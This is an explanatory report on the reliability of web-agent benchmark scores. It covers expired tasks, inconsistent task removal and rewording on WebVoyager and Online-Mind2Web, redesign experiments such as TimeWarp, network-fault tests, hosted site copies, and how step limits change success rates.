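Several teams have rechecked old lists of tasks and counted the tasks that no longer worked. Their criteria differ, so the percentages below do not form a single trend over time.

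| Tasks | When checked | Result | Checked by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 780 from Mind2Web, none with specific dates or times | 2024, about a year after release | 96 (12%) expired | *WebCanvas* |
| 542 in Mind2Web-Live | Over three months in 2024 | 7 (1.3%) expired; the recorded route changed for 11 more (2.0%) | *WebCanvas* |
| 650 from Mind2Web | By early 2025 | 47% invalid or with an outdated recorded route | Xue and colleagues |
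| 643 in WebVoyager | Late 2025 | About 48 (7%) impossible; another 50 (8%) needed new dates | Awadallah and colleagues |
| 300 in Online-Mind2Web | November 2025, about seven months after publication | 36 (12%) invalid or behind CAPTCHAs | *Online Mind2Web* |

The 96 expired tasks out of 780 are probably the best guide to how fast tasks ordinarily expire. *WebCanvas* had already left out every task with a specific date or time, so these 96 expired because the sites' content or services had changed. A list that includes dated tasks, such as flights and hotel stays, should lose tasks faster.

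The 47% figure includes more than expired tasks, so it is not clear evidence that decay had sped up sharply by 2025. If a shoe shop moves its size filter to another menu, the route that Mind2Web recorded is outdated, but an agent can still find the shoes. A test that compares the agent's clicks with the recorded route can no longer use that task, while a live benchmark that judges the outcome still can. The share of tasks that no agent could complete must therefore have been lower than 47%, perhaps much lower.

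Tasks in Mind2Web-Live expired more slowly. Seven expired in three months, or about 5% a year if the rate stays constant. Because seven is a small count, the plausible range is about 2% to 10% a year, still below 12%. The rate was probably lower because people had just checked all 542 tasks and removed the ones that had already failed, so the remaining tasks were presumably on more stable sites. A newly checked list may therefore lose tasks slowly at first, even when the collection it came from has lost them quickly.

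In Online-Mind2Web, 12% of tasks became unusable in only about seven months, but that figure includes tasks that still exist behind a CAPTCHA. It doesn't separate these from tasks that were lost because a site removed a feature, and bot checks can spread faster than sites lose features.

Expired tasks that nobody repairs lower a score the same way blocked attempts do. An agent that solves 60% of working tasks scores 52.8% once 12% of the list has expired. To match an older agent's published score of 60%, a new agent tested at that point would have to solve about 68% of the working tasks. These figures assume that the expired tasks were of average difficulty and that the judge fails every attempt at them.

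### Who decides that a task is impossible?

WebVoyager's creators have not kept it up to date, so each team decides which tasks to drop. Convergence removed 3 tasks and OpenAI removed 35, though both published their results in January 2025. The websites can't have changed enough within a few weeks to explain the difference. Skyvern removed 8 tasks that it called invalid. Browser Use removed 55 as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues found that many of these were merely difficult.

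This matters because removing hard tasks raises a score in the same way as solving them would. Browser Use reported 89% on the remaining 588 tasks, which is about 523 successes. If the agent would have solved k of the 55 removed tasks, its score on the full set would be

(0.89 × 588 + k) / 643

The agent's score on all 643 tasks would be 81.4% if it had solved none of the 55 (k = 0) and 89.9% if it had solved all of them (k = 55). To keep its 89%, it would have had to solve 49 of the 55, which seems unlikely for tasks that its own developers had labelled impossible. If the tasks were impossible, 89% is the fairer measure of the agent, and 81.4% is useful only for comparing it with an agent tested on all 643. If they were only difficult, the agent should have attempted them, and its true score lies between 81.4% and 89.9%.

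The same calculation works for any evaluation that states how many tasks it kept:

| Agent | Tasks scored | Reported score | Full-set score if it fails all removed tasks | Full-set score if it solves all removed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with set-of-marks | about 595 | 90.6% | 83.8% | 91.3% |
| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 81.4% | 89.9% |
| Operator | 608 | 87% | 82.3% | 87.7% |
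| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

If every agent had failed all the tasks its testers removed, Skyvern would move from fourth place to first and Browser Use from second to last. Nobody knows whether the agents would have failed those tasks, but the possibility is enough to put the published ranking in doubt. The scores also come from different judges and different dates.

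The ranges cover only removed tasks. Editing a task doesn't change the task total, but each edited task can shift a WebVoyager score by up to 0.16 points. The 50 tasks that Awadallah and colleagues re-dated could therefore shift a score by at most 7.8 points. The real effect is probably far smaller, because most of the re-dated tasks should be about as hard as before.

Akkil and colleagues suggest formally retiring impossible tasks from a benchmark and recalculating all earlier scores without them. This would keep a leaderboard consistent, but recalculating scores requires the result of every attempt, and most of the WebVoyager evaluations they reviewed reported only success rates.

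### New dates and new wording

Re-dating a task can change how much work it takes. Suppose a hotel site's calendar opens on the current month and moves forward one month per click. An agent that needs a room for 1 January 2026 must click three times in October 2025 but once in December. Each click uses part of the step budget and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. The task's wording is the same in both months, so comparing the two task files would show no difference.

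Teams also choose different dates. According to Akkil and colleagues, the developers of Agent-E added eight months to each date, while many other teams do not explain what they did. Awadallah and colleagues moved the Bali stay by two years. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks by three years. Setting dates relative to the day of the test would keep the time between the test and the task's dates constant.

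Changing only the year in a task's dates also changes the days of the week. One WebVoyager task asks for a hotel near the Louvre "for the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", but those dates ran from Sunday to Tuesday. In 2023 they ran from Friday to Sunday, so somebody may have already updated the year once. If a tester changes the year to 2027, the "weekend" runs from Wednesday to Friday. An agent can then follow the dates or look for an actual weekend, and the judge has to decide which counts as correct.

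Dates without a year never expire, but how far away they are depends on when the task is run. The Houston to Newark flight on 11 February was three months away in November 2025 but eleven months away in March 2026, so selecting the date took more clicks and the airline might not yet have opened its schedule for booking. Awadallah and colleagues designed WebTailBench to stay valid at least through November 2025 and said they might refresh it periodically after that. Some of its tasks use relative dates such as "next Tuesday", which stay equally close, but a concert or job vacancy can still disappear.

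Rewording a task can change it more than updating its date does. WebVoyager originally asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, while Skyvern's version asks for at least 4.5 stars. Akkil and colleagues point out that a perfect rating is much harder to find and often requires going through several pages of search results. The original task could also become harder over time, since a single four-star review can pull a recipe's average below five. Skyvern's 85.8% score partly reflects an easier task list, though Skyvern may have had a good reason for the edit.

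Other rewordings make the task clearer without obviously making it easier. The Louvre task began with "Book a highly-rated hotel", although the agent only had to find one. Akkil and colleagues changed "Book" to "find" so that an agent wouldn't look for a payment page and a judge wouldn't fail it for stopping early. Even this kind of correction can shift the scores, because an agent that used to fail by taking the instruction literally may now pass.

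### Replacing tasks without changing the total

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web after finding many broken tasks in Mind2Web. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They also promised to replace any task that became outdated or impossible with a new one of similar difficulty. According to the dataset page, *Online Mind2Web*, they updated 36 tasks on 3 November 2025.

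This keeps the benchmark usable and avoids arguments about which tasks to leave out. But the total is 300 both before and after the update, so readers can't tell from it which version a team used. Awadallah and colleagues report results on 300 tasks and ran OpenAI's models in October and November 2025, a period that spans the update. The maintainers add a date to the identifier of each updated task, so readers can tell the versions apart if a team publishes its task file.

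Replacing a task that has become impossible can raise scores even if the new task is as difficult as the old one originally was, because agents always fail an impossible task. If all 36 tasks had been impossible and an agent solved half of their replacements, its score would rise by six points without the agent having improved. The benchmark's difficulty levels are also based on the number of steps a person takes, which may not match how hard a task is for an agent. Eight steps through ordinary links are probably easier for most agents than eight steps that include a price slider.

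OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, publishes the verdicts of both human annotators and the automatic judge on each task. Anyone who can test only some of the tasks can use these verdicts to recalculate older agents' scores on the same tasks. This works when tasks have been removed but not when they have been replaced, because no older agent has attempted the new versions. The recalculated scores still come from runs on earlier versions of the sites.

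### How much can a reduced task set raise a score?

The best documented task cuts are in *Back to Basics*, which a University of Utah group published in October 2026. The paper introduces MiniWeb, a collection of 65 synthetic websites for training and testing small agents, and also tests the agents on live sites. Before the live tests, the team reduced WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 and Online-Mind2Web from 300 to 280.

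For WebVoyager, the Utah team started from the 595 tasks that Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft had kept. It removed all 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks because the site blocked the team's network on nearly every visit. In two runs of the full set, 93% of the attempts on that site ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with at most 2.4% on any other site. The team also dropped 16 tasks that it had run with their old wording instead of Microsoft's updated text. The list of 48 impossible tasks dates from 2025, and the Utah team did not describe rechecking the other tasks. Any that had expired since then would still count as failures.

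No comparable list of impossible tasks exists for Online-Mind2Web, so the team removed only sites that blocked it. It removed a site if at least half of the attempts there ended at a bot check or a similar barrier, which excluded nine sites with 20 tasks. The evidence was solid for Google Shopping, which blocked all eight attempts, but thinner for the others. Six of the nine sites had a single task and therefore only two attempts each, and one of them, phys.org, blocked only one of its two. Drugs.com, which had more tasks, was removed after blocking 9 of 16 attempts, while apartments.com blocked 5 of 16 and was kept.

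These rules apply whether or not an agent solved a task, which protects the comparison from the most obvious kind of bias. Their results still depend on the team's network, though. Another team might be able to reach Cambridge Dictionary but not a different site, and Liu and colleagues kept the dictionary's 43 tasks in their set. The Utah team also saw more bot checks as it sent more requests from one address, so a large test can change how the sites it runs on behave.

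The team ran one of its agents on the full and the reduced sets, which shows what the cuts did. If testers remove m of n tasks, the score rises by

m / (n − m) × (s − r)

where s is the agent's success rate on the full set and r is its success rate on the removed tasks. A cut has a large effect only if it removes many tasks and the agent did much worse on them than on the rest.

| Benchmark | Tasks removed | Score on the full set | Success on the removed tasks | Score on the reduced set |
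| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | 107 of 643 | 60.3% | 17 of 107 (16%) | 69.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 20 of 300 | 25.7% | about 4 of 20 (20%) | 26.1% |

Removing the tasks on blocked sites raised the agent's score by almost nine points on WebVoyager. It added less than half a point on Online-Mind2Web, because the team removed few tasks and the agent had done nearly as well on them as on the others. The agent had solved some tasks on sites that the team classed as blocked, presumably because some attempts got through, and removing a whole site discards those attempts too.

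The 17 successes on the removed WebVoyager tasks are surprising because the team had removed those tasks as impossible, blocked or outdated. Only about six attempts on Cambridge Dictionary in the two runs did not end in a report of a bot check. Unless the judge passed attempts that reported being blocked, at least 11 of the successes therefore came from the 64 tasks removed as impossible or outdated. Either GPT-4o was too lenient as a judge, or some of those tasks still worked. An agent can sometimes find an acceptable answer even when a task contains an old date.

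The Utah team says that its live results are "not comparable with numbers reported on the full sets". Comparisons within the paper are safer, because every agent faced the same 536 or 280 tasks. The 69.2% score becomes misleading when someone copies it into a table of WebVoyager scores. Liu and colleagues reduce that risk by printing the task set next to each result, using "F595" for the Microsoft version. Readers can then see that two scores come from different task lists, even if they don't have the results for individual tasks that they would need to recalculate the scores.

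## Can the effect of site drift be isolated?

Researchers can isolate part of the effect of site drift by testing the same agent on several versions of a copied website. These tests measure how much a redesign or a failed page load changes the agent's success rate. They leave out expired dates, changes in stock and bot checks, which also affect scores on live websites.

### Why a second live test is not enough

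Suppose a team tests an agent on WebVoyager, repeats the test a year later, and sees the score fall from 70% to 60%. In the meantime, some sites have changed their layout, others sell different products or block more visitors, and the team has edited the expired tasks. If the agent runs on a company's hosted model, the company may have changed the model too. The ten-point drop is the combined effect of all these changes. Causes are hard to separate even in a single live test. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that rates online shops on how well agents can use them, points out that a failure on a live site mixes the agent's shortcomings with the site's restrictions.

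A team can keep the model fixed by saving a copy of its weights, but everything else keeps changing at once. *TimeWarp*, a benchmark from the University of Utah, gives three more reasons to avoid the live web. Large redesigns take years, so the tests would too. The right answers change along with the pages. Bot checks interrupt automated tests and will probably get stricter. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, is no substitute, because an agent that leaves the saved pages gets an error, and the archive limits how fast testers can request pages.

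### Six versions of the same three sites

The Utah researchers instead built three small sites: an encyclopedia with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site with articles from Wikinews, and a shop with about 1.18 million Amazon products. Each site has one database and six interchangeable designs. For the encyclopedia, versions 1 to 5 imitate Wikipedia in 2001, 2002, 2003–04, 2005–22 and 2023–25. Version 6 is a plain control design that doesn't imitate any period.

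The tasks and the data are the same in every version. One task is to count the sound bars the shop sells for under $150, and the answer is always two. But the way an agent finds the answer changes between versions. The 2001 encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and finds an article only if the agent types the exact title. The current news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the current shop shows pop-up advertisements. A program checks the answers to 229 of the 231 goals, so judging adds little noise.

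The researchers reconstructed the old designs from archived pages with the help of coding agents, and had to guess what a 2001 Wikipedia article looked like from the site's home page. They measured the results and found that the designs change over time as history would suggest. For example, layouts built from tables disappear and pages that adapt to phone screens arrive. However, the researchers don't claim that any version matches a particular year exactly.

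They tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Some agents received each page as HTML or as an accessibility tree, the simplified outline that browsers produce for screen readers. Others received plain screenshots or screenshots with labels on the page elements ("set-of-marks"). Each score below comes from 103 goals and three runs, with at most 30 steps per attempt.

| Agent and what it receives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Range |
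| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, accessibility tree | 29.1% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 31.7% | 24.9% | 29.5% | 6.8 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 8.1 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% | 18.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7% | 15.2% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 21.7% | 6.5 |
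| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshots | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshots | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 2.6 |

The clearest result is in the third row, where Qwen-3 VL 8B solved eight times as many tasks on version 4 as on version 1, although the questions and answers were identical. When the same model read the accessibility tree, its scores differed by at most about eight points.

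Even that eight-point range may be largely due to chance. Each score comes from 309 attempts, and at these success rates chance alone could spread six scores by about six points with no real difference between the designs. The ranges for the text agents, 6.5 to 8.1 points, are barely larger than that, but an 18.8-point range is far larger than chance would produce.

The researchers conclude that agents using screenshots are more vulnerable to redesigns than agents reading text. That holds for marked screenshots, at least with the Qwen models, but there is little evidence for it with plain screenshots. Gemma's results varied less with plain screenshots than with text, and Qwen-3 VL 8B solved almost nothing with them on any version, so a redesign could hardly lower its success rate.

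People scored 97.1% on all six versions, which suggests that the old designs are not inherently much harder. The identical scores may partly reflect how the tasks were tested, though. Participants first did each task on one randomly chosen version, then repeated only the tasks they had failed and some of the harder ones on all six. The easy tasks presumably count as solved on every version because someone solved them on one.

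#### A redesign can change the ranking

With marked screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B averaged 11.9% across the six versions and Gemma 11.0%. Gemma scored higher on versions 1, 2 and 3, while Qwen scored higher on versions 4, 5 and 6, by as much as 6.6 points. A test on only one version could therefore have put either model ahead, even though neither had changed. Between versions 3 and 4, Qwen gained 13.6 points and Gemma 4.5, so no single correction for the new design would suit both.

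Training on one design can make an agent more fragile. The researchers trained Qwen-3 4B, a text model, on a stronger model's successful attempts on version 1. This raised its score on version 1 from 22.0% to 23.0% but lowered its score on version 5, a modern design, from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training it on versions 1 to 5 instead raised its score on version 6, which it had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. MindAct, which learned from saved pages and did worse than GPT-4 on live sites, may have had the same problem as the model trained only on version 1.

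One of the paper's statistics should carry less weight. The "flip rate" is the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one version and fails on at least one other, and the researchers read such flips as failures caused by the version. For the untrained Qwen-3 4B it was 75.3%. But that agent's average success rate was 20.4%, and an agent with a 20.4% chance on every goal and every version would flip on

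1 − 0.796⁶ − 0.204⁶ ≈ 75%

of them by luck alone. Real goals differ in difficulty, which would lower the figure somewhat, but the flip rate clearly can't separate the effect of a design from ordinary inconsistency.

### Do stronger models cope better?

The models in *TimeWarp* are small, and even the best untrained one solved fewer than a third of the tasks. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight larger models from the major developers on ten generated websites with 149 tasks, and disturbed the sites in controlled ways. One disturbance resized, rotated and shifted page elements, another cluttered the page's code with decoys and broken-up text, and a third added pop-ups. The agents received both screenshots and HTML. The scores below are the share of intermediate checkpoints passed, not of tasks completed.

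| Model | Clean site | Shifted layout | Cluttered code | Pop-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 54.8% | 57.9% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 53.7% | 55.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 45.7% | 52.4% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 49.6% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 41.6% | 51.5% | 42.3% |

Every model scored lower under every disturbance, but the size of the drop varied. With the shifted layout, Claude Opus 4.5 fell 13.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 5.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 on the clean sites, 3.4 behind with the shifted layout, and ahead again with pop-ups. Leads this small could be due to chance. The differences between the models' drops are more convincing, and they agree with *TimeWarp*. The size of the drops is less informative about ordinary drift, because companies rarely rotate buttons when they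 redesign a site.

An earlier experiment, *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025), found even larger swings. It gave seven agents fifteen simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in apps whose colours, fonts and text varied between versions. The agents were fairly consistent when they repeated a task in the same version of an app, but across versions the average success of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 63% to 4%. Some versions had German text or deliberately misleading descriptions, so the extremes may not reflect normal redesigns. The apps are also purpose-built and simpler than real products, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes in its review of such benchmarks.

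### WebEvolve's version-aware tests

*TimeWarp* compares whole eras of web design. *WebEvolve* (Ge, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is intended to track smaller changes as they happen, but the paper is a progress report from March 2026, when much of the design was still a plan.

The idea is to crawl a site regularly and store each version as a map, in which the points are pages and buttons and the lines are the actions that connect them. Comparing two maps shows what has changed. If the usual route through a task crosses a changed part of the map, the system flags that task for a new test. Testers would then know which tasks a redesign could have affected, which they can't tell from a falling average score. An agent also has to visit the page that contains the evidence, so it can't pass by guessing the answer.

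The first results cover one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on four sites, and most of the differences are small. On Linkding, a bookmark manager, the agent scored 81.8% on the oldest version and 86.4% on the three later ones, a difference of one task in 22. On an imitation of Amazon it scored between 50% and 75%, but each version had only eight tasks. The differences involved more tasks on the other two sites. The agent completed 35 of 50 hard tasks on the 2023 imitation of TikTok and all 50 on the 2024 one, and it passed 30 of 38 tasks on the oldest Wikipedia copy and every task on the newer ones.

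Some failures came from the copies themselves. In one Amazon task, the agent reached the shopping cart but still failed because the check looked for the word "basket" in the page's address, and the copy's address used a different word. On the 2025 TikTok copy, the search button was visible but the agent's clicks didn't register. A tester who looked only at the success rates would have attributed both failures to site drift. Any rebuilt site could have similar faults, so testers need to read the failed attempts before blaming the new design.

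### Network and server failures

A live site can also fail for a few seconds and then recover. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) measures how such failures affect an agent by placing a proxy, a program that can alter web traffic, between the agent and the site. Without any changes to the agent or the benchmark, the proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error message or hold back the scripts that make its buttons work.

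One study ran GPT-4o on WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager, using a different harness for each benchmark. It then repeated the tests with an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
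| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

The agents often gave up as soon as they saw an error, and the average attempt on WebArena fell from 12.6 steps to about 3. A server error did less damage on WebVoyager, where the agent goes to Google when a site fails and could continue from there. Adding one instruction recovered nearly all of the loss on WebVoyager but did not meaningfully help with network errors on REAL.

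The harness's browser software also affected results. Delaying scripts by more than five seconds clearly hurt the two agents that used Playwright, while the WebVoyager agent, which used Selenium, did worse only after 30 seconds. Two teams using different browser software could therefore lose different numbers of points on the same slow site on the same day.

The drops show how much a fault lowers the success rate when it occurs, but the experiment doesn't measure how often real sites produce such faults. If a share q of attempts meets a fault, and the fault lowers the success rate from s to f, the overall score is s − q(s − f). Assuming that the fault affected every attempt in the experiment, the WebVoyager figures for network errors imply that a 5% fault rate would lower the score by 0.05 × (42 − 2) = 2 points. The drop would be smaller with a harness that restarts after environment errors.

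### What a hosted copy keeps and loses

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) uses copies of sites such as Airbnb, Amazon and Uber, with fixed prices, availability, dates and time zones, so a hotel room available today will still be available next year. For tasks that change something, such as a booking, a program compares the site's stored data before and after the attempt. Testers can also switch on slow pages or errors.

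This makes results much easier to repeat. Garg and colleagues reported that GPT-4o completed 16 of 112 tasks (14.3%) with the basic agent that comes with the benchmark. Kara and colleagues later ran GPT-4o with the same agent and got 19 tasks (17.0%), although they used a language model to score every task. Two single runs could agree this closely by luck, but outside tests of OpenAI's browser agent on live benchmarks differed by far more.

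The copies lose some of what makes the live web difficult. Agents start already logged in, there are no CAPTCHAs, and part of the data is AI-generated. Each site has one fixed design, so a model that happens to suit that design gets an advantage that testers can't see. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebForge* that such clean sites make agents look more robust than they are. Their system has language models generate new websites and then add cookie notices, pop-up advertisements and network delays. This restores only the nuisances that the designers thought of, and a real site may change in other ways.

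### Do scores on copies predict live scores?

If agents ranked differently on copies than on real sites, copies would be of little use for choosing an agent. The most direct comparison is in *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of long, tedious tasks on self-hosted sites. Its developers also wrote 70 similar tasks for real websites and ran three models on both.

| Model | Live sites | Self-hosted sites |
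| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 31.4% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 3.4% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which is some evidence that testing on copies can identify the better model. This is an easy test, though, because GPT-4o would come last on almost any benchmark. On the live sites, GPT-5 beat Gemini by only five tasks out of 70.

No standard adjustment converts a score on a copied site into a live score. GPT-5 scored 17 points lower on the live sites than on the copies, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher. On the offline version of WebVoyager in *Mage-VL-Cowork*, models scored lower than in their reported live results. The tasks or the judges also differed in these comparisons, so none of these gaps measures only the effect of copying a site.

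### Reading a live score from a year ago

A redesign could have made last year's score too high or too low for today's sites. In *TimeWarp*, most agents did better on version 4 than on version 3. Almost all of them then did worse on version 5, which imitates current designs. Except for Llama-3.1 8B, which solved almost nothing, every untrained agent that used text or marked screenshots scored between 1 and 8 points lower on version 5 than on version 4. Many of these losses are small enough to be chance, but they are all in the same direction. For small models, an old score is therefore somewhat more likely to be too high than too low if the site has since had a similar redesign.

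These losses can't be converted into a yearly correction, because sites don't change at a steady rate. The fourth version of the encyclopedia represents Wikipedia from 2005 to 2022, so an agent tested at any time in those 17 years would have seen roughly the same design. Other sites might change twice in one year. A correction in points would also have to differ between agents, since the same redesign helped one model three times as much as another.

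The ranking changes in these experiments involved agents with similar scores, so a narrow lead in last year's results is weak evidence about which agent is better now. A lead of 30 points is more reliable. Results for an agent trained heavily on one period's pages need more caution than results for one trained on varied designs.

None of the experiments on fixed data measures how many points agents have lost to expired tasks, changed content or new bot checks. Those losses depend on the sites and dates, and a tester can measure them only by rerunning the old agent on the current sites.

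## How does the step limit change the success rate?

Rerunning an old agent on today's websites measures drift only if the agent has the same step limit as before. Some published tests stop agents after 15 steps, while others allow 500, and a higher limit has raised some agents' success rates on live benchmarks by ten percentage points or more. Other agents stop on their own long before the limit, so extra steps don't help them. This means no single correction can convert a 30-step score into a 100-step score.

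### Success within B steps

Let T be the number of steps an agent would take before stopping by itself, and let S(B) be the probability that an attempt is correct and ends within B steps:

S(B) = P(correct and T ≤ B)

A correct hotel search that takes 24 steps counts under a budget of 30 and under a budget of 100. One that takes 60 steps counts only under the budget of 100. No attempt can count under the smaller budget and fail under the larger one, so S(B) can't fall as B grows. For a smaller budget b and a larger budget B,

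0 ≤ S(B) − S(b) ≤ P(T > b)

Raising the step limit can increase the success rate by at most the share of attempts still running when the lower limit is reached. If a 30-step limit stops 8% of attempts, a higher limit can add at most 8 percentage points. When testers publish this share next to the success rate, readers can see how much a higher limit could have raised the score.

All this assumes that the agent behaves the same way under every budget. It may not if the harness shows the model how many steps remain, since a model with five steps left might skip a check. The assumption also fails if the harness requires an answer at the limit. With a 30-step limit, an agent with the right hotel on its screen at step 30 would pass, but with 100 steps it might keep looking and choose a worse one. Under either rule, S(B) can fall as B grows.

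Instructions can change how long an agent works. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports that prompting an agent to interact for longer, with no extra training, raised its success rate on web tasks. An agent that is told its step limit is therefore best treated as a different agent at each limit.

Changing the step limit during training also changes the agent. In *WebGym* (2026), a large collection of web tasks for training, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with limits of 15, 30 and 45 steps on easy, medium and hard tasks respectively, then trained it again with limits of 10, 20 and 30. Its best success rate on unfamiliar websites rose from 38.2% to 42.9%. The researchers suggest that the tighter limits discouraged long, aimless exploration. This result is consistent with the rule above because the limits applied during training and the two versions had learned different habits.

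### An invented example of a reversed ranking

Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks on the same day and get these results, which are invented:

| | Within 30 steps | Within 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 50% | 52% |
| Agent B | 40% | 60% |

Agent A leads by 10 points with a limit of 30 steps, and agent B leads by 8 points with a limit of 100. If both scores rose evenly between those limits, the agents would tie at about 69 steps. Both rankings are valid, since agent A is the better choice for someone who needs quick answers and agent B is better for someone who can leave it running.

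Unequal step budgets make the comparison worse. A leads by 12 points if it gets 100 steps and B gets 30, more than its lead under either shared budget. Swapping the budgets puts B ahead by 10 points.

A comparison between agents with different step limits can still be informative when the agent with the lower limit wins. If an agent limited to 30 steps beats one allowed 100, the difference in limits can't explain its lead, unless extra steps would have lowered its success rate.

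### Measured effects on live websites

Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of step limits in *MolmoWeb*, a report on a family of open web agents from the Allen Institute for AI. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on four live benchmarks with limits of 30 and 100 steps. The model read each page as an accessibility tree, and any attempt that reached the limit counted as a failure.

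Two other papers each measured the effect on one benchmark. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Apple model on Online-Mind2Web. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduced 200 longer tasks for the live web, such as building a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons while keeping each surgeon's page open.

| Benchmark | Agent | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Change in points |
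| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | Gemini 3 Flash | 74.4% (30 steps) | 85.6% (100) | +11.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Gemini 3 Flash | 34.8% (30) | 44.8% (100) | +10.0 |
| DeepShop | Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1% (30) | 55.3% (100) | +10.2 |
| WebTailBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1% (30) | 63.5% (100) | +1.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Weblica-8B | 32.6% (15) | 39.2% (30) | +6.6 |
| Odysseys | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% (100) | 76.5% (200) | +32.0 |
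| Odysseys, 76 hard tasks | Qwen-3.5-9B | 1.3% (100) | 1.3% (200) | 0 |

Gemini gained about ten points on three of the four benchmarks. The extra steps removed 44% of its failures on WebVoyager, so running out of steps was a major reason it failed there, but they removed only 15% on Online-Mind2Web. The tiny gain on WebTailBench is surprising because many of its tasks are long. Gemini may have given up early on the tasks it couldn't do, or bot checks may have stopped it, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

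The same table in the MolmoWeb report shows how unequal step limits can mislead. In the same kind of harness, GPT-5 scored 41.9% on Online-Mind2Web with 30 steps, 7 points above Gemini with the same limit. But Gemini also had a 100-step run, so comparing each model's highest listed score would put Gemini 3 points ahead.

Some of these agents barely benefited from more steps. Weblica-8B gained 6.6 points when its step limit doubled, but Kar and colleagues found almost no gain for Qwen3-VL-8B, the base model they trained it from. A likely reason is that the base model gets stuck. In *WebGym*, it often repeated one action on a page that didn't change, and an agent in that loop fails whether the limit is 15 steps or 30.

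#### Longer tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving when its budget ran out. Jang and colleagues report the share of Odysseys tasks it had completed in full at several points:

| Steps | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 44.5% | 50.5% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 76.5% |

The paper also gives the 100-step figure as 86 of 200 tasks, or 43%. With 100 steps, Opus failed most often because it kept gathering information and never wrote the document the user wanted. More steps helped with that. GPT-5.4 more often failed by writing a sensible plan and then stopping after a few steps, which a higher limit can't fix.

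Part of the rise at 200 steps seems to come from the scoring rule. Jang and colleagues calculate that Opus would score at most 86% even if every attempt still running at step 200 eventually succeeded. Since 29 attempts were still running, about 10 of them must already have counted as successes. Their judge checks whether the agent met each requirement at some point, so an attempt can pass even if the agent never stops. Under the MolmoWeb rule, those 10 attempts would fail and the score would be about 71.5%. Two teams with the same 200-step limit could therefore report scores 5 points apart because they treat unfinished attempts differently.

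Qwen-3.5-9B completed one of the 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no others by step 200. Only 8 of its attempts were still running at step 200, so unlimited steps could have raised its total to at most 9 of 76, or 11.8%. Opus rose from about 10% to 64.5% on the same tasks.

### The desktop case

Live websites can change between a 30-step run and a 100-step run, so small differences in their success rates are hard to interpret. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications, mostly avoids this problem because testers can reset the computer before each attempt.

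The benchmark's early results, from GPT-4-generation agents limited to 15 steps per task, are now out of date. The best success rate for that group in *OSWorld-Human* (2025) is 11.7%. The same leaderboard later included agents with 50 and 100 steps, so comparisons between old and new entries reflect differences in step limits as well as in agents.

*Agent S2* (2025) gives results for one harness at limits of 15 and 50 steps. For larger step limits, *OpenCUA* (2025) reports results for open models on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and *OS-Symphony* (2026) lists scores on a similar set of Windows tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

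| Benchmark | Agent | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.0% (15 steps) | 34.5% (50) |
| OSWorld | Agent S2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% (15) | 33.7% (50) |
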